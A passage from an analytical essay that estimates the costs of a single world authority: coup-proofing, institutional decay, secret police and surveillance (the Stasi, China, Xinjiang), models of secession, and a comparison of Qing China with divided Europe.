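Coup-proofing can also make an army fight badly. An army that promotes officers for loyalty, restricts large exercises and discourages units from talking to each other is harder to turn against the ruler but less useful in battle. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares the armies of Iraq, Iran, North Vietnam and South Vietnam and finds that these practices did a lot of damage to their performance in battle. Iraq fought poorly in the early years of its war with Iran. Saddam Hussein later relaxed some of the restrictions, and in 1988 his army recaptured the Faw peninsula. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* also contrasts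 personally loyal, coup-proofed armies with professional ones that suppress outside threats more efficiently.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers should choose incompetent officers to guard against a coup. In their model, competent officers cost no more than incompetent ones, but weapons cost money. A ruler who worries about a coup therefore does better to hire good officers and give them fewer resources than to hire bad officers who will waste more. McMahon and Slantchev cite the treatment of senior Iraqi officers after the war with Iran as support.

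If restrictions made a force 30 percent less effective (an invented figure), the authority would need about 1.4 times as much of it to do the same work. Military spending of 1.0 percent of world output would rise to 1.4 percent. The loss of effectiveness might matter less than it did to Iraq, because the authority would not have to fight another large professional army unless a breakout had already succeeded. Most of its soldiers would be holding territory, which requires less training in large exercises. But scattered garrisons depend on junior officers who can act without waiting for orders, which a ruler afraid of coups tends to forbid.

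Machine enforcers might not take bribes or try to rule, but the authority would still have to control the people who program and command them.

### Would an authority without rivals decay?

The costs of control might also rise over time. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government would probably work badly. In one post, he wrote that it would suffer more than most organisations from what he calls "empire bias". He expects it to over-reach, promise more than it can deliver and leave people visibly worse off. He also expects it to get less loyalty than nations do, because it would have no outside enemy to unite people, and to underestimate how serious people's complaints are.

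One commenter under the post argued that large countries must have worse governments, because their large markets should make them more efficient, yet they are not more efficient overall. But small countries such as Denmark can sell to the whole world if trade is fairly open, so a large home market may not be much of an advantage.

Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, divides systems into those that keep improving and those that rot. Industries with many competing firms and whole biospheres go on innovating, while individual organisms, firms, empires, legal codes and large software systems become more rigid with age. In software, for example, programmers keep adding features that make one part of a program depend on another, until changes become so difficult that it is easier to start again. Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to, and suggests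 counting the risk of rot among its costs.

The evidence he cites on firms is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but a firm's chance of dying in a given year, unlike a person's, does not seem to depend on its age. Slow growth may only mean that the firm has already sold its product to most of the people who want it.

The comparison with industries suits the question better because it concerns competition. Innovation falls sharply when a few firms dominate an industry. Two of the papers Hanson cites test an "inverted U", in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition and lower at both extremes. A world authority would be at the worst extreme as the only supplier of government, but it need not be the only supplier of anything else. Drug companies and carmakers could compete under it as they do now, unless it restricted them.

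Most empires had neighbours, and when invaders destroy an empire, it is hard to tell how much it had decayed and how much its enemies had improved. Hanson later cited a study of several hundred premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply during its first two centuries and then levelled off.

A world authority with no neighbours might also decline without collapsing. Hanson wrote that it could preserve itself more easily, even if it was harmful, because nobody outside could threaten it. The comparison with empires is therefore less reassuring than the survival figures suggest. Without the outside corrections that Bostrom listed, a badly run authority could waste money for centuries.

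Some of the decay could occur without a singleton. Hanson notes that policies on medicine, nuclear power, aviation and finance are already converging, because officials in different countries belong to the same international community and don't want to depart from its consensus. If rival states copy each other's mistakes, a divided world benefits less from its variety, and only the additional loss should be attributed to the singleton.

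A singleton might also preserve competition within its borders. One of the two friends in *A Brief Chat on World Government* thinks large organisations naturally become dysfunctional without competitive pressure, but still imagines a workable world government as a coordinating body above smaller states that compete economically and culturally. A commenter on the conversation doubts that foreign competition keeps governments honest. The commenter thinks the US government would be much the same if no other country could compete with it, because its own politics keep it stable.

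Regions could compete for residents and companies if people were free to move and each region could set its own taxes and rules. The world authority would then handle weapons and a few other planetary problems, and a region that banned a useful technology would see its neighbours do better.

This would weaken Hanson's objection considerably, but it would make security more expensive. A region with its own taxes, police and research institutes could build a secret army more easily than one run from the centre, so the authority would need more inspectors or a larger force. It would also have to resist taking over regional functions, since no outside rival would punish it for doing so. The United States and the European Union have both moved powers to the centre over time, though their members still compete.

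Hanson thinks the weaknesses of large governments may not be permanent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he considers a system he calls futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If it worked, large governments could become much more efficient. But he worries about a competent world government with bad goals.

### A small loss of growth

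Even a slight loss of innovation would matter a lot if it lasted. Suppose a singleton saves the 2.5 percent of world output that governments now spend on their armed forces, and has no overhead. If its growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than a divided world's, as in the example of constant surveillance, the lost output cancels the saving after about 25 years, and the singleton is poorer from then on.

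If ending rivalry saves a more realistic 1.5 percent of output, the gain lasts only 15 years. In the invented example at the start, the singleton saved 0.6 percent after paying its overhead, and that gain would last six years.

With a saving of 2.5 percent, the accumulated losses from slower growth take about 50 years to catch up with the accumulated gains. Discounting the future gives the early gains more weight, but the growth loss still outweighs the saving unless the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by about 4 percentage points. In most long-term calculations the gap is smaller.

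A slowdown in growth of 0.1 points would cancel the saving, but nobody has measured whether a singleton would slow growth by that much, or at all. Rivalry has produced inventions, including radar and the first satellites, but it has also kept many engineers working on weapons with few other uses. Growth might be faster if the singleton spent its savings on research, since an extra 2.5 percent of output would roughly double what the world spends on research and development. Someone who expects competition inside the singleton to work well can reasonably expect no slowdown.

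The loss would also end if the world reached technological maturity, the state in which nearly all achievable technologies have been developed, because a singleton could no longer fall behind by inventing too slowly. Suppose maturity means an output 100 times today's. A divided world growing at 2 percent a year would get there in about 233 years, and a singleton growing at 1.9 percent in about 245. Toward the end of that time, the singleton would be around 20 percent poorer than the divided world. After the twelve-year delay, both would have the same technology, and any saving on security would continue for as long as the singleton lasted. This assumes that the singleton reaches maturity, but one that banned an important branch of research might never do so.

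Technological maturity would not remove the other agency costs, since officials could still take bribes and generals could still plot. Nor would it stop an unchallenged bureaucracy from growing. If the hypothetical singleton's overhead of 3.4 percent of output grew by one-hundredth of its value each year, it would pass the divided world's 4.0 percent after about 16 years.

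## What does suppressing dissent cost?

Even with honest officials and loyal generals, a world authority could face millions of people who wanted it gone. The cost of suppressing them is the last item in its enforcement overhead. Economists who study what determines the size of countries have found a reason to expect more such people in a bigger state.

### Why a bigger state has more people who want to leave

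*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models the size of countries as a trade-off. A large country shares the cost of its courts, embassies and central bank among many taxpayers. But everyone in it has to live under the same laws and foreign policy, which become less popular as the population becomes more varied.

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, give a version that is easy to work with. People live along a line from 0 to 1, and those who live close together want similar policies. Each country puts its government in the middle of its own stretch. A government costs a fixed amount *G* however many people it serves, and a person at distance *d* from it loses h × d, because its policies do not suit them. With *N* countries of equal size, the average distance is 1/(4N), so the average person bears a cost of

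G × N + h/(4N)

If the countries trade freely, this is lowest when

N = √(h/4G)

(Barriers to trade favour fewer and larger countries, because a small one then has a small market.)

In an invented example, each government has a fixed cost of 0.01 percent of world output, and a person at one end of the line loses 4 percent of their income if the government sits at the other end. The efficient number of countries is then ten, and the average person bears a total cost of 0.20 percent of income. A single world state would spend only 0.01 percent of world output on government, but the average person would lose 1 percent of income to policies they dislike.

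One state does better than two only if *h* is no more than 8G, meaning the average loss from disagreement is at most twice the cost of the government. A government's fixed costs are tiny compared with world income, so people would have to agree about nearly everything for one state to do better.

This loss doesn't yet count toward the singleton's enforcement overhead, because a person who dislikes a law but obeys it costs the authority nothing. But the loss gives people a reason to leave, and the authority pays when it has to stop them from leaving.

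Dictators want bigger countries than their subjects do. Alesina and colleagues describe rulers who maximise their own income but have to keep a fraction *δ* of the population content enough not to rebel. With free trade, these rulers divide the world into √(hδ/2G) countries. The example again gives ten countries if they need the support of half the population, but only one country if they need the support of one person in 200. The ruler most likely to want a singleton would therefore be one who could ignore almost everybody, and that ruler would have the most opponents to suppress.

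### Peace makes leaving look safe

These calculations leave out war. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, add it by letting people from different countries have disputes. Each person has an amount *e* at stake, and force settles the dispute with probability *p*, in which case the country that spends more on defence gets a larger share. In equilibrium the countries spend equally, so nobody gains anything, and each person pays

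(1 − 1/N) × pe/2

for defence. In a single state this is zero.

Suppose that people have 7 percent of their income at stake in disputes with foreigners and that force settles half of them, so that *pe* is 3.5. The costs, as percentages of income, are then:

| Number of countries | Government | Disagreement | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.65 |
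| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 1.78 |

The single state is now the cheapest, but about 53 percent of its people would gain from splitting it in two and would vote to do so. People who live far from the government would value one closer to their wishes at 1 percent of income, while an army and a second government would cost them only about 0.89 percent. The split would raise the average cost from 1.01 to 1.40 percent. People near the old capital would bear most of the increase, which the others have no reason to consider when they vote. Majority voting leads to about √((h − pe)/2G) countries, which is five in the example.

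A singleton that kept the peace for a century would make people less afraid of what might happen without it. If the long peace persuaded them that force would settle only one dispute in seven, the number would rise to twelve. Spolaore (2012) reports in *The Economics of Political Borders* that scholars sometimes call this "Sallust's theorem", after the Roman historian who thought that fear of Carthage had held Rome together.

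Alesina and Spolaore assumed that people in the same country never fight each other, which is more plausible for a small country than for a world state. They noted that including the cost of keeping internal order would not change their results if that cost were the same per person in every country, but would favor smaller countries if it were higher per person in larger ones.

Spolaore's survey includes a simple model of a state that fights to stay together. Three equal regions share one government, which saves each of them two-thirds of the cost *F* of running its own. The government follows the wishes of the central region, and the other two want to leave. Both sides buy weapons, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on them. If each outer region loses as much from living under policies it doesn't want as a separate government would cost, the rebels have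 an even chance of winning, and the two sides together spend a third of *F*. However strongly the rebels want to leave, the fight never costs more than two-thirds of *F*, which is a third of the 2*F* that the union saves the three regions in total.

The spending is limited because people in the central region fight only to keep their own tax saving. A dictator who kept the saving from all three regions would have three times as much at stake, and the spending could then approach the union's total saving. The ruler of a single world authority would have still more to lose, because one region's departure would end the authority's supremacy and restart the arms race. Even a democratic authority might therefore fight harder than the people in Spolaore's central region.

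### What secret police cost

East Germany had the most thorough political police in the Soviet bloc. In 1989 the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people, or one employee for every 180 people and one informant for every 87. The Stasi's budget was about 4 billion marks a year, a little over 1 percent of the country's output.

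At the same density, a world authority would have 46 million secret police officers and 94 million informants. If each officer cost $30,000 a year, the force would cost about $1.4 trillion a year, or 1.2 percent of world output. That is slightly more than Bostrom's hypothetical cost of putting a camera on everyone.

Not all of the Stasi's staff worked against dissidents. About 11,000 belonged to a guards regiment, and several thousand spied on foreign countries. But the Stasi's budget leaves out the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany. Although their main job was to face NATO, Soviet troops had helped crush an uprising there in 1953, and there were about 20 Soviet soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, the ratio planners use for occupations.

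Other communist governments managed with far fewer secret police. According to the historian Jens Gieseke, the Soviet Union had one for about every 600 people and Poland one for every 1,600. At the Polish ratio, a world authority would need 5 million officers, costing only 0.14 percent of world output. But Poland also had the bloc's largest opposition movement, the trade union Solidarity, with nearly 10 million members by 1981. The government had to declare martial law and send in the army to suppress it.

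Higher security spending did not save East Germany's government. When crowds filled the streets of Leipzig in October 1989, the Stasi knew who many of the organisers were, but the government did not use force and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Stasi was dissolved within months.

### China's security budget

China publishes its domestic security spending, which journalists often compare with its defence budget. The researcher Adrian Zenz calculated that domestic security cost 1.24 trillion yuan in 2017, about a fifth more than defence, which suggests that the government fears its own people more than foreign armies.

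Sheena Greitens's *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017) argues that comparing China's domestic security spending with its defence spending is misleading, because most of the domestic money goes to ordinary policing. The budget category also covers courts, prosecutors and prisons. Any large country with a modest army could spend more on these than on defence without holding any political prisoners.

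The gap between the two budgets has also closed. Both were about 1.38 trillion yuan in 2021, and in 2022 defence was larger, at 1.48 trillion yuan against 1.44 trillion for domestic security. Domestic security spending in 2022 was about 1.2 percent of China's output. The Institute for Economics & Peace's estimate for police, courts and prisons worldwide comes to 1.5 percent, so China spends no more than average on this measure. But the budget leaves out some of the work of control, because internet companies, for example, pay thousands of censors themselves.

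In Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, Zenz found that security spending nearly doubled in 2017 to about 58 billion yuan, roughly 5 percent of the region's output. If regions producing a tenth of world output needed this much policing, the extra cost over ordinary policing would be about 0.35 percent of world output.

That figure is well below the 0.8 to 2.3 percent estimated earlier for occupation troops in places with a tenth of the world's people. Adding the two would count some of the work twice, because police who control a region do much of what the troops do. Xinjiang may also have been relatively cheap to control. It has under 2 percent of China's population, so the government could bring in police and money from the rest of the country, and its people had no army.

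The budget also omits what the detainees would have produced. In 2018, members of a United Nations committee cited estimates that the authorities were holding as many as a million people, which would be about one in 13 of the region's workers. Some worked in detention, and many came from poor villages, so the lost output was probably less than a thirteenth of the region's total. It could still easily have matched the police budget.

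### What people stop producing

People who think a neighbour may be informing on them have a reason to avoid strangers and keep their ideas to themselves. This should make it harder to start a business or find a job through friends. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch tested this in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), using the Stasi's records of where its informants lived.

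The three economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district borders. Each district office had its own recruiting practices, so these counties could have very different numbers of informants for reasons unconnected with the people who lived there. Simply comparing heavily watched counties with lightly watched ones would not have been enough, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants in places that were already troubled. The economists then used surveys taken after German reunification in 1990 to see how people in these counties were doing.

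People from the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and had less confidence in public institutions. They also earned less, were more often out of work and were less likely to run their own business. These differences persisted long after the Stasi had closed.

The method compares places with more and fewer informants within the same police state, so it cannot measure what East Germans lost by living in a police state at all. The full cost was probably larger. But the losses came after the regime fell, when a market economy began to reward trust and initiative. They may have been smaller under central planning, which rewarded both less.

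If surveillance as dense as the Stasi's reduced incomes by 1 percent, the lost output would be nearly as large as the Stasi's budget. The total cost of such surveillance under a single world authority might therefore be about twice what the authority spent on it.

Evidence from China suggests that some kinds of repression are cheaper. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched government purchasing contracts with reports of protests and found that local governments bought more facial recognition systems after unrest.

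The four economists used the weather to test whether the systems reduced protest. People protest more on fine days, but in places that had already bought more of the technology, fine weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere.

They also found that firms with these contracts went on to develop more new software, for both private customers and the government, and were more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. Spending on repression can therefore subsidize an industry, which offsets some of the cost.

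This weakens the claim that repression must hold back innovation, but only for the industry that sells the tools of repression. The study did not cover what filmmakers, scholars or internet companies lost because of censorship. A fall in protests also does not mean that people had become happier. If they were just as angry but more afraid, the authority would have to keep paying for cameras for as long as it ruled.

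### Would rule without rivals be cheaper?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005), in excerpts from a chapter he was writing, that a world government would make tyranny much easier to maintain.

The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last long. War ended Nazi rule in Germany after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. But a state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or it will fall dangerously behind, and what they learn destroys their faith in the system.

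A world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no richer neighbor for its subjects to envy, and it could shut out every outside influence. Caplan therefore considers movement toward world government the great political danger, alongside any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, but his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) argues that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep them in power. The rest, in his view, was an attempt to turn ordinary selfish people into willing servants of the state. If he is right, a world dictator who wanted only to stay in office could run a much cheaper system of repression than Stalin did.

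Hanson expects a world government with no outside enemy to preserve itself more easily than nations do, but to win less loyalty and face more complaints. On Overcoming Bias, he predicted that the world will probably try a stronger world government soon, that the attempt will probably end badly, and that many people will vow never to try again. He advises supporters to work on better ways of governing first.

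Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* supports Hanson's side. Its three superstates fight an endless war that none can win, and the war keeps all three governments in power. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6* rejects Orwell's idea that poverty keeps people obedient, but accepts that totalitarian governments survive by making their subjects afraid of vicious foreign enemies. A singleton would have no foreign enemies, so it would have to find another kind. It might accuse dissidents of planning a breakout, and because some of them would be, people could not easily tell when the accusation was false.

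Two of Caplan's readers disagreed about whether a constitution could prevent this. One argued that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The other answered that a would-be dictator with no foreign enemy would lack the usual excuse for taking extra powers.

East Germany offers a test of Caplan's claim about outside influences, because most East Germans could watch West German television, while those around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. The political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that people who could watch the Western channels were *more* satisfied with the East German government. They seem to have watched mostly for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear. But the study concerns the general public, and Caplan's argument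 is mainly about future leaders, who travel abroad and read secret reports on how the economy is really doing.

Caplan and Hanson could both be right, since the cost of repression is roughly the number of dissidents multiplied by the cost of controlling each one. Caplan's argument implies a lower cost per dissident, because nobody abroad would shelter or finance them. Hanson's implies more dissidents, because the state would have no enemy. If the number doubled and the cost of each halved, the total would stay the same. Nobody has measured either effect for a state with no neighbours.

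The cost of suppressing dissent could fall over time. The first generation under a world authority would remember independent countries, and many would want theirs back. Their grandchildren would know of independent countries only from old books and films, which the authority might ban.

### No way out

People who hate their government can sometimes move to another country, which affects both what the government spends and what it takes in. Between 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, around 2.7 million people left East Germany. After that, the government kept nearly 50,000 border troops, mostly to stop its own people from leaving. It also sold about 33,000 political prisoners to West Germany for roughly 3.4 billion West German marks.

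A single world authority would save the cost of guarding such a border, but it could not expel its critics or sell them to a neighbour, so it would have to persuade, tolerate or imprison them.

The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, considers losing the ability to leave one of the main dangers of world government. Moving lets people choose the government they live under, whereas a single vote almost never changes an election. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, people would have nowhere to go. Somin acknowledges that a world state might make it easier to move between regions by abolishing border controls, which would help people who disliked their regional government but not those who opposed the world government.

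Somin also warns that a democratic world government might not stay democratic. He supposes that the chance of its becoming a dictatorship is 1 percent a year and says that this adds up to 37 percent over a century. The correct figure is 63 percent, because 37 percent is the chance that it would remain a democracy for the whole century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). His assumption therefore supports his argument more strongly than he says. Nobody knows whether 1 percent is right, and Somin himself thinks the chance of outright global totalitarianism within the next century or two is much less than 50 percent.

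An estimate of what a democratic world authority would cost should include the risk that it becomes a dictatorship. As an invented example, if repression cost 0.1 percent of output a year under democracy and 2 percent under dictatorship, and the authority had a 1 percent chance each year of permanently becoming a dictatorship, the expected cost of repression after a century would be about 1.3 percent of output a year.

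### Ruling by consent

Most governments collect taxes without policing every taxpayer. The political scientist Margaret Levi explained why in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) with the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people choose to pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. It is only *quasi*-voluntary because the government punishes those it catches cheating, partly to reassure honest taxpayers that they are not being taken advantage of.

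Compliance of this kind is very cheap. The US Internal Revenue Service spends about 35 cents to collect each $100 of tax, and it audits fewer than 1 percent of individual returns. Someone who considered only the odds of being audited would often cheat.

But consent is only part of the reason. The agency estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of their income when an employer withholds the tax, and 55 percent when nobody else reports the income to the government. Many people who seem to comply willingly also cheat when the government cannot see what they earn. A world authority that ruled by consent would still need inspectors for anything that regions could hide, and hidden weapons are much more dangerous than hidden cash income.

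Levi's two conditions would also be harder to meet for 8 billion people. Someone in Peru deciding whether to obey would have to believe that people in Pakistan and Norway were obeying too. Published inspection reports could help by showing each region that the others had let the inspectors in.

The best way for a world authority to win consent may be to decide very few questions. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it decided only a tenth of the disputed questions and left the rest to ten regional governments. The average person would lose 0.10 percent of income from the centre's decisions and 0.09 percent from regional decisions. All the governments together would cost 0.11 percent, so the total would be 0.30 percent, compared with 1.01 percent for a centralised world state and 1.78 percent for ten armed countries. Nobody would benefit any longer from splitting the centre in two, because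 policies they liked better would be worth at most 0.1 percent of income to them and defence would cost nearly nine times that.

The example treats every question as equally contentious. Even a narrow authority would control weapons, and few things matter more to a government than having an army. Alesina and colleagues list defence and foreign policy among the matters a country cannot easily leave to its regions. The people of a nuclear power might care more about losing their missiles than about all other questions combined, and limiting the authority's remit would not reduce that objection.

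The authority's remit also has to match the threats it faces. If individuals could build terrible weapons from common ingredients, the authority would need the kind of surveillance that Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found so damaging, even if it passed few laws.

A narrow authority could compensate regions that still wanted to leave, for example by charging them lower taxes. Spolaore points out that such payments could in theory keep every region in an efficient union. These payments would be transfers, so their only cost would be the output lost through higher taxes elsewhere. But a region that accepts the deal gives up its chance to leave, and the centre can then stop paying.

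Countries have sometimes solved this problem with an outside guarantor. After separatist violence in the German-speaking Italian province of Bolzano in the 1960s, Italy signed a treaty with Austria in 1971 that gave the province more autonomy and let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. A singleton would have no neighbour to sign such a treaty with and no higher court to settle disputes. Only its own constitution would bind it to its promises, and Somin notes that limits on central power tend to give way in a crisis.

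It may also matter whether the authority starts with few powers or gives them up later. In a model that Spolaore describes, more decentralisation makes regions less likely to break away only if the state is already highly decentralised. In a centralised state, a little more autonomy can make them more likely to leave. The level of decentralisation at which this reverses is lower where force matters less. Some scholars believe that federal arrangements made it easier for the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia to break up, since each republic already had its own government. A centralised world authority that granted more autonomy to save money on repression could therefore end up spending more.

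The European Union holds its members by consent. Its budget is about 1 percent of their income, and it has no army or police force to make them obey. When Britain voted to leave, the other members negotiated for several years and let it go. If a singleton let a region leave and form its own army, it would no longer be a singleton.

The authority could, however, let a region opt out of everything except the ban on weapons. The region would run its own courts, taxes and schools, pay nothing toward the authority's other work, and admit inspectors. If the region kept to those terms, the authority would not need to suppress anyone there.

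## Were large unified states cheaper than divided regions?

No singleton has ever existed, so the nearest evidence comes from empires that ruled most of the world their subjects knew. They are an imperfect test because every empire had outside enemies and paid for frontier armies that a singleton would not need, and none had modern communications. When rebels took the Chinese city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach the emperor in Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. A singleton would therefore probably spend less on soldiers than these empires did, and lose less from not knowing what was happening in its territory. But it would also lack an outside enemy, which can keep generals loyal and subjects obedient.

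The most useful comparison is between China and western Europe, which are about the same size. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades, and in 1300 the continent had 114 independent states.

### What Europeans and Chinese paid

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, compare the taxes that governments collected per person, in grams of silver a year:

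| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 210.6 | 189.4 | 228.2 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |
| France | 43.5 | 48.7 | 77.6 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

The average European paid about five times as much tax as the average Chinese person in 1750 and more than eight times as much in 1780. Silver may have bought more in China, but the gap is nearly as large when measured against the cost of bare subsistence, since taxes in 1750 came to 27 percent of that cost in Europe and 6 percent in China.

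*Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011, an early draft) gives a silver budget for 1766 under the Qing, China's last dynasty (1644–1911). The peacetime army cost 24.9 million of the 41 million taels, or 61 percent (a tael was 37.3 grams of silver). China had roughly 265 million people, so the army cost about 3.5 grams of silver per person, less than 2 percent of a subsistence income. The full cost was somewhat higher, because garrisons also received rice that peasants had paid as tax.

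The historian John Brewer estimated that eighteenth-century Britain spent 75 to 85 percent of its budget on its armed forces and debts from earlier wars. In 1750, a year of peace, that would have been more than 80 grams of silver per person. Britain was unusual, but if the average European government spent only half its taxes this way, it spent 29 grams per person, about eight times the Chinese figure.

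The Qing army had about 800,000 men, or 3 per 1,000 people. France had about 150,000 soldiers in peacetime, or 7 per 1,000 people, and about 340,000 during its wars of the 1690s, or 17 per 1,000.

Size alone does not explain the difference. Khan writes in *The warfare state*, a post for Discover magazine, that the Song dynasty (960–1279) spent about 80 percent of its budget on the military, even though its government was unusually civilian. It shared the region with strong northern states that it never managed to conquer. The Qing came closer to having no rivals. In 1755 they defeated the Zunghars, the last great nomadic power on the Asian grasslands, and their military spending then fell in real terms until the 1850s.

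### Cheap to run, expensive to lose

Ko, Koyama and Sng explain these differences with a model in which people live along a line. An army weakens with distance from its capital. Rulers keep whatever tax money they don't spend, but they lose power if they leave too many people unprotected.

A single ruler who controls the whole line and faces no outside threat spends nothing on the army. Two rulers would each have to arm, because the border lies where their armies are equally strong, and a ruler who builds a stronger army than his rival pushes it outward and gains taxpayers. Both would be better off if they cut their forces together.

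A unified empire is cheaper than competing states in peacetime but suffers more when invaded. Suppose a ruler must protect 80 percent of the people to prevent a revolution. An emperor protects exactly 80 percent and leaves the rest exposed, perhaps cutting taxes to keep people quiet. Two competing rulers may protect more than 80 percent without meaning to, because they have already built large armies to use against each other.

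The model's empire needs no army because its people rebel only when they lack protection. A real authority would also face people who wanted different laws or their own state, so the model's figure of zero army spending is not an estimate of what a single world authority would spend.

The record of disasters fits the model. Before 1750, China had five wars that killed more than five million people, and Europe had two. These death tolls are highly speculative and consist mostly of deaths from hunger and disease. China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, during the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century, and may have fallen by another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed. Europe's only comparable fall after the end of Rome was due to plague.

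Population estimates for these centuries are poor, especially for periods of war. Official records show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but the historian Cao Shuji puts the later figure at 23 million. Officials had failed to count many people who were still alive.

Ko and colleagues point out that the worst of these wars involved nomads or people of nomadic origin. A singleton would have no nomads at its border, but it could still face a revolt like the one started in 755 by An Lushan, a general who commanded several of the emperor's frontier armies. The Tang dynasty survived that revolt, but with far less control over its provinces.

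### Why the Qing taxed so little

Sng argues that low taxes, which look like a benefit of unity, were also a sign of weakness, because the emperor couldn't stop his officials from taking money for themselves.

The lowest official, the county magistrate, governed about 100,000 people in 1700 and nearly 300,000 in 1850. The emperor had 56 censors in the provinces to watch about 1,500 magistrates and their superiors. A top-priority report took ten days to travel between Shanghai and Beijing. Local conditions varied so much that the court could not set a single rate for the surcharges that covered the cost of collecting taxes. One emperor said privately that he considered magistrates honest if they added no more than 10 percent.

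In Sng's model, an official who extorts a share *e* of his district's income *Y* gains e × Y. The chance that the ruler catches him rises faster and faster as *e* increases. If it rises with the square of *e*, the official does best by taking

e = Y/s

where *s* measures how strict the supervision is. Peasants revolt if taxes and extortion together take more than a share *r* of their income, so the highest safe tax rate is r − e. (This simplified version leaves out the rich, who could complain to the court and so escaped extortion.)

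As an invented example, let r be 30 percent and s be 2,000:

| District income | Extortion | Highest safe tax | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 25% | 25 |
| 300 | 15% | 15% | 45 |
| 500 | 25% | 5% | 25 |

Growth first raises the ruler's revenue and then lowers it, because a richer district is more tempting to rob. Better supervision postpones the decline. If s doubled to 4,000, extortion in the richest district would fall to 12.5 percent and revenue would rise to 87.5. A world authority with modern records would have a much higher s than the Qing did, but it would also have much more income to protect.

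Sng argues that paying officials more to keep them honest, as Becker and Stigler proposed, would have cost too much. An official who can steal $1,000 with a 20 percent chance of being caught would need more than $4,000 in extra pay to stay honest, so the ruler loses less by letting him steal.

In the early nineteenth century, by one estimate, the average magistrate stole 30,000 taels a year on top of a salary and official supplement of at most about 2,300. Across 1,500 counties, that comes to 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the treasury annually in the 1840s. Most of the stolen money was a transfer from peasants to officials, so it does not count toward the empire's resource cost. But it used up what the peasants could afford to pay and left little for the state.

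Sng also finds that regions further from Beijing had more thinly spread counties and lower land taxes per person. Distance from two earlier capitals, Kaifeng and Nanjing, did not have this effect on the number of counties, which suggests that the Qing had not simply inherited the pattern. The published version, *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng 2014), keeps the main argument.

The Qing state shrank relative to China's population as the population grew. In 1685 its revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population at a basic standard, but by 1848 only 2.3 percent. In the four southern provinces for which Sng lists troop numbers, there were about 5.6 soldiers per 1,000 people in the 1760s and 2.6 around 1820. The real drop was probably smaller, since the earlier census seems to have missed many people. During the Opium War with Britain, the emperor tried to save money by ordering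 troops on the coast to start going home as soon as the first fighting stopped, before he had a peace agreement.

Other historians give different reasons for the low taxes. Kaske, a historian at Leipzig University, traces the austerity of the early nineteenth century to an ideology that treated fixed tax quotas as sacred. Deng (2021), in *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911*, describes minimal public finance that lasted more than five centuries, and links it to benevolent rule and an alliance between the state and the peasants. Some economists argue that emperors could not credibly promise not to confiscate officials' wealth, so they chose to leave officials unsupervised and let them collect some of it out of sight.

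Sng accepts that the emperors talked about benevolence but thinks they had practical reasons to keep taxes low. The Ming had raised the land tax three times in less than thirty years, and a peasant uprising overthrew them in 1644. The average burden was still modest, but the poor paid far more than their share. If Sng is right, a single world authority with better supervision could avoid the problem. If the low taxes came from ideology, the Qing are weaker evidence about the effect of size.

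### The bill for the Taiping war

China was at peace internally, with few interruptions, from the early 1680s until 1796, when the White Lotus rebellion broke out in the highlands of central China. The dynasty took eight years to defeat it. Estimates of the cost range from about 100 million to 200 million taels, or two to five times the 1766 budget.

A much larger rebellion began in the southern province of Guangxi in 1850. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed that he was the younger brother of Jesus and called his state the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom. The movement had grown for several years in hills where the government had little presence, and by the time troops arrived in strength it had thousands of armed followers. The rebels captured Nanjing in 1853 and held it until 1864. In the terms used for a singleton, the authority noticed this breakout too late.

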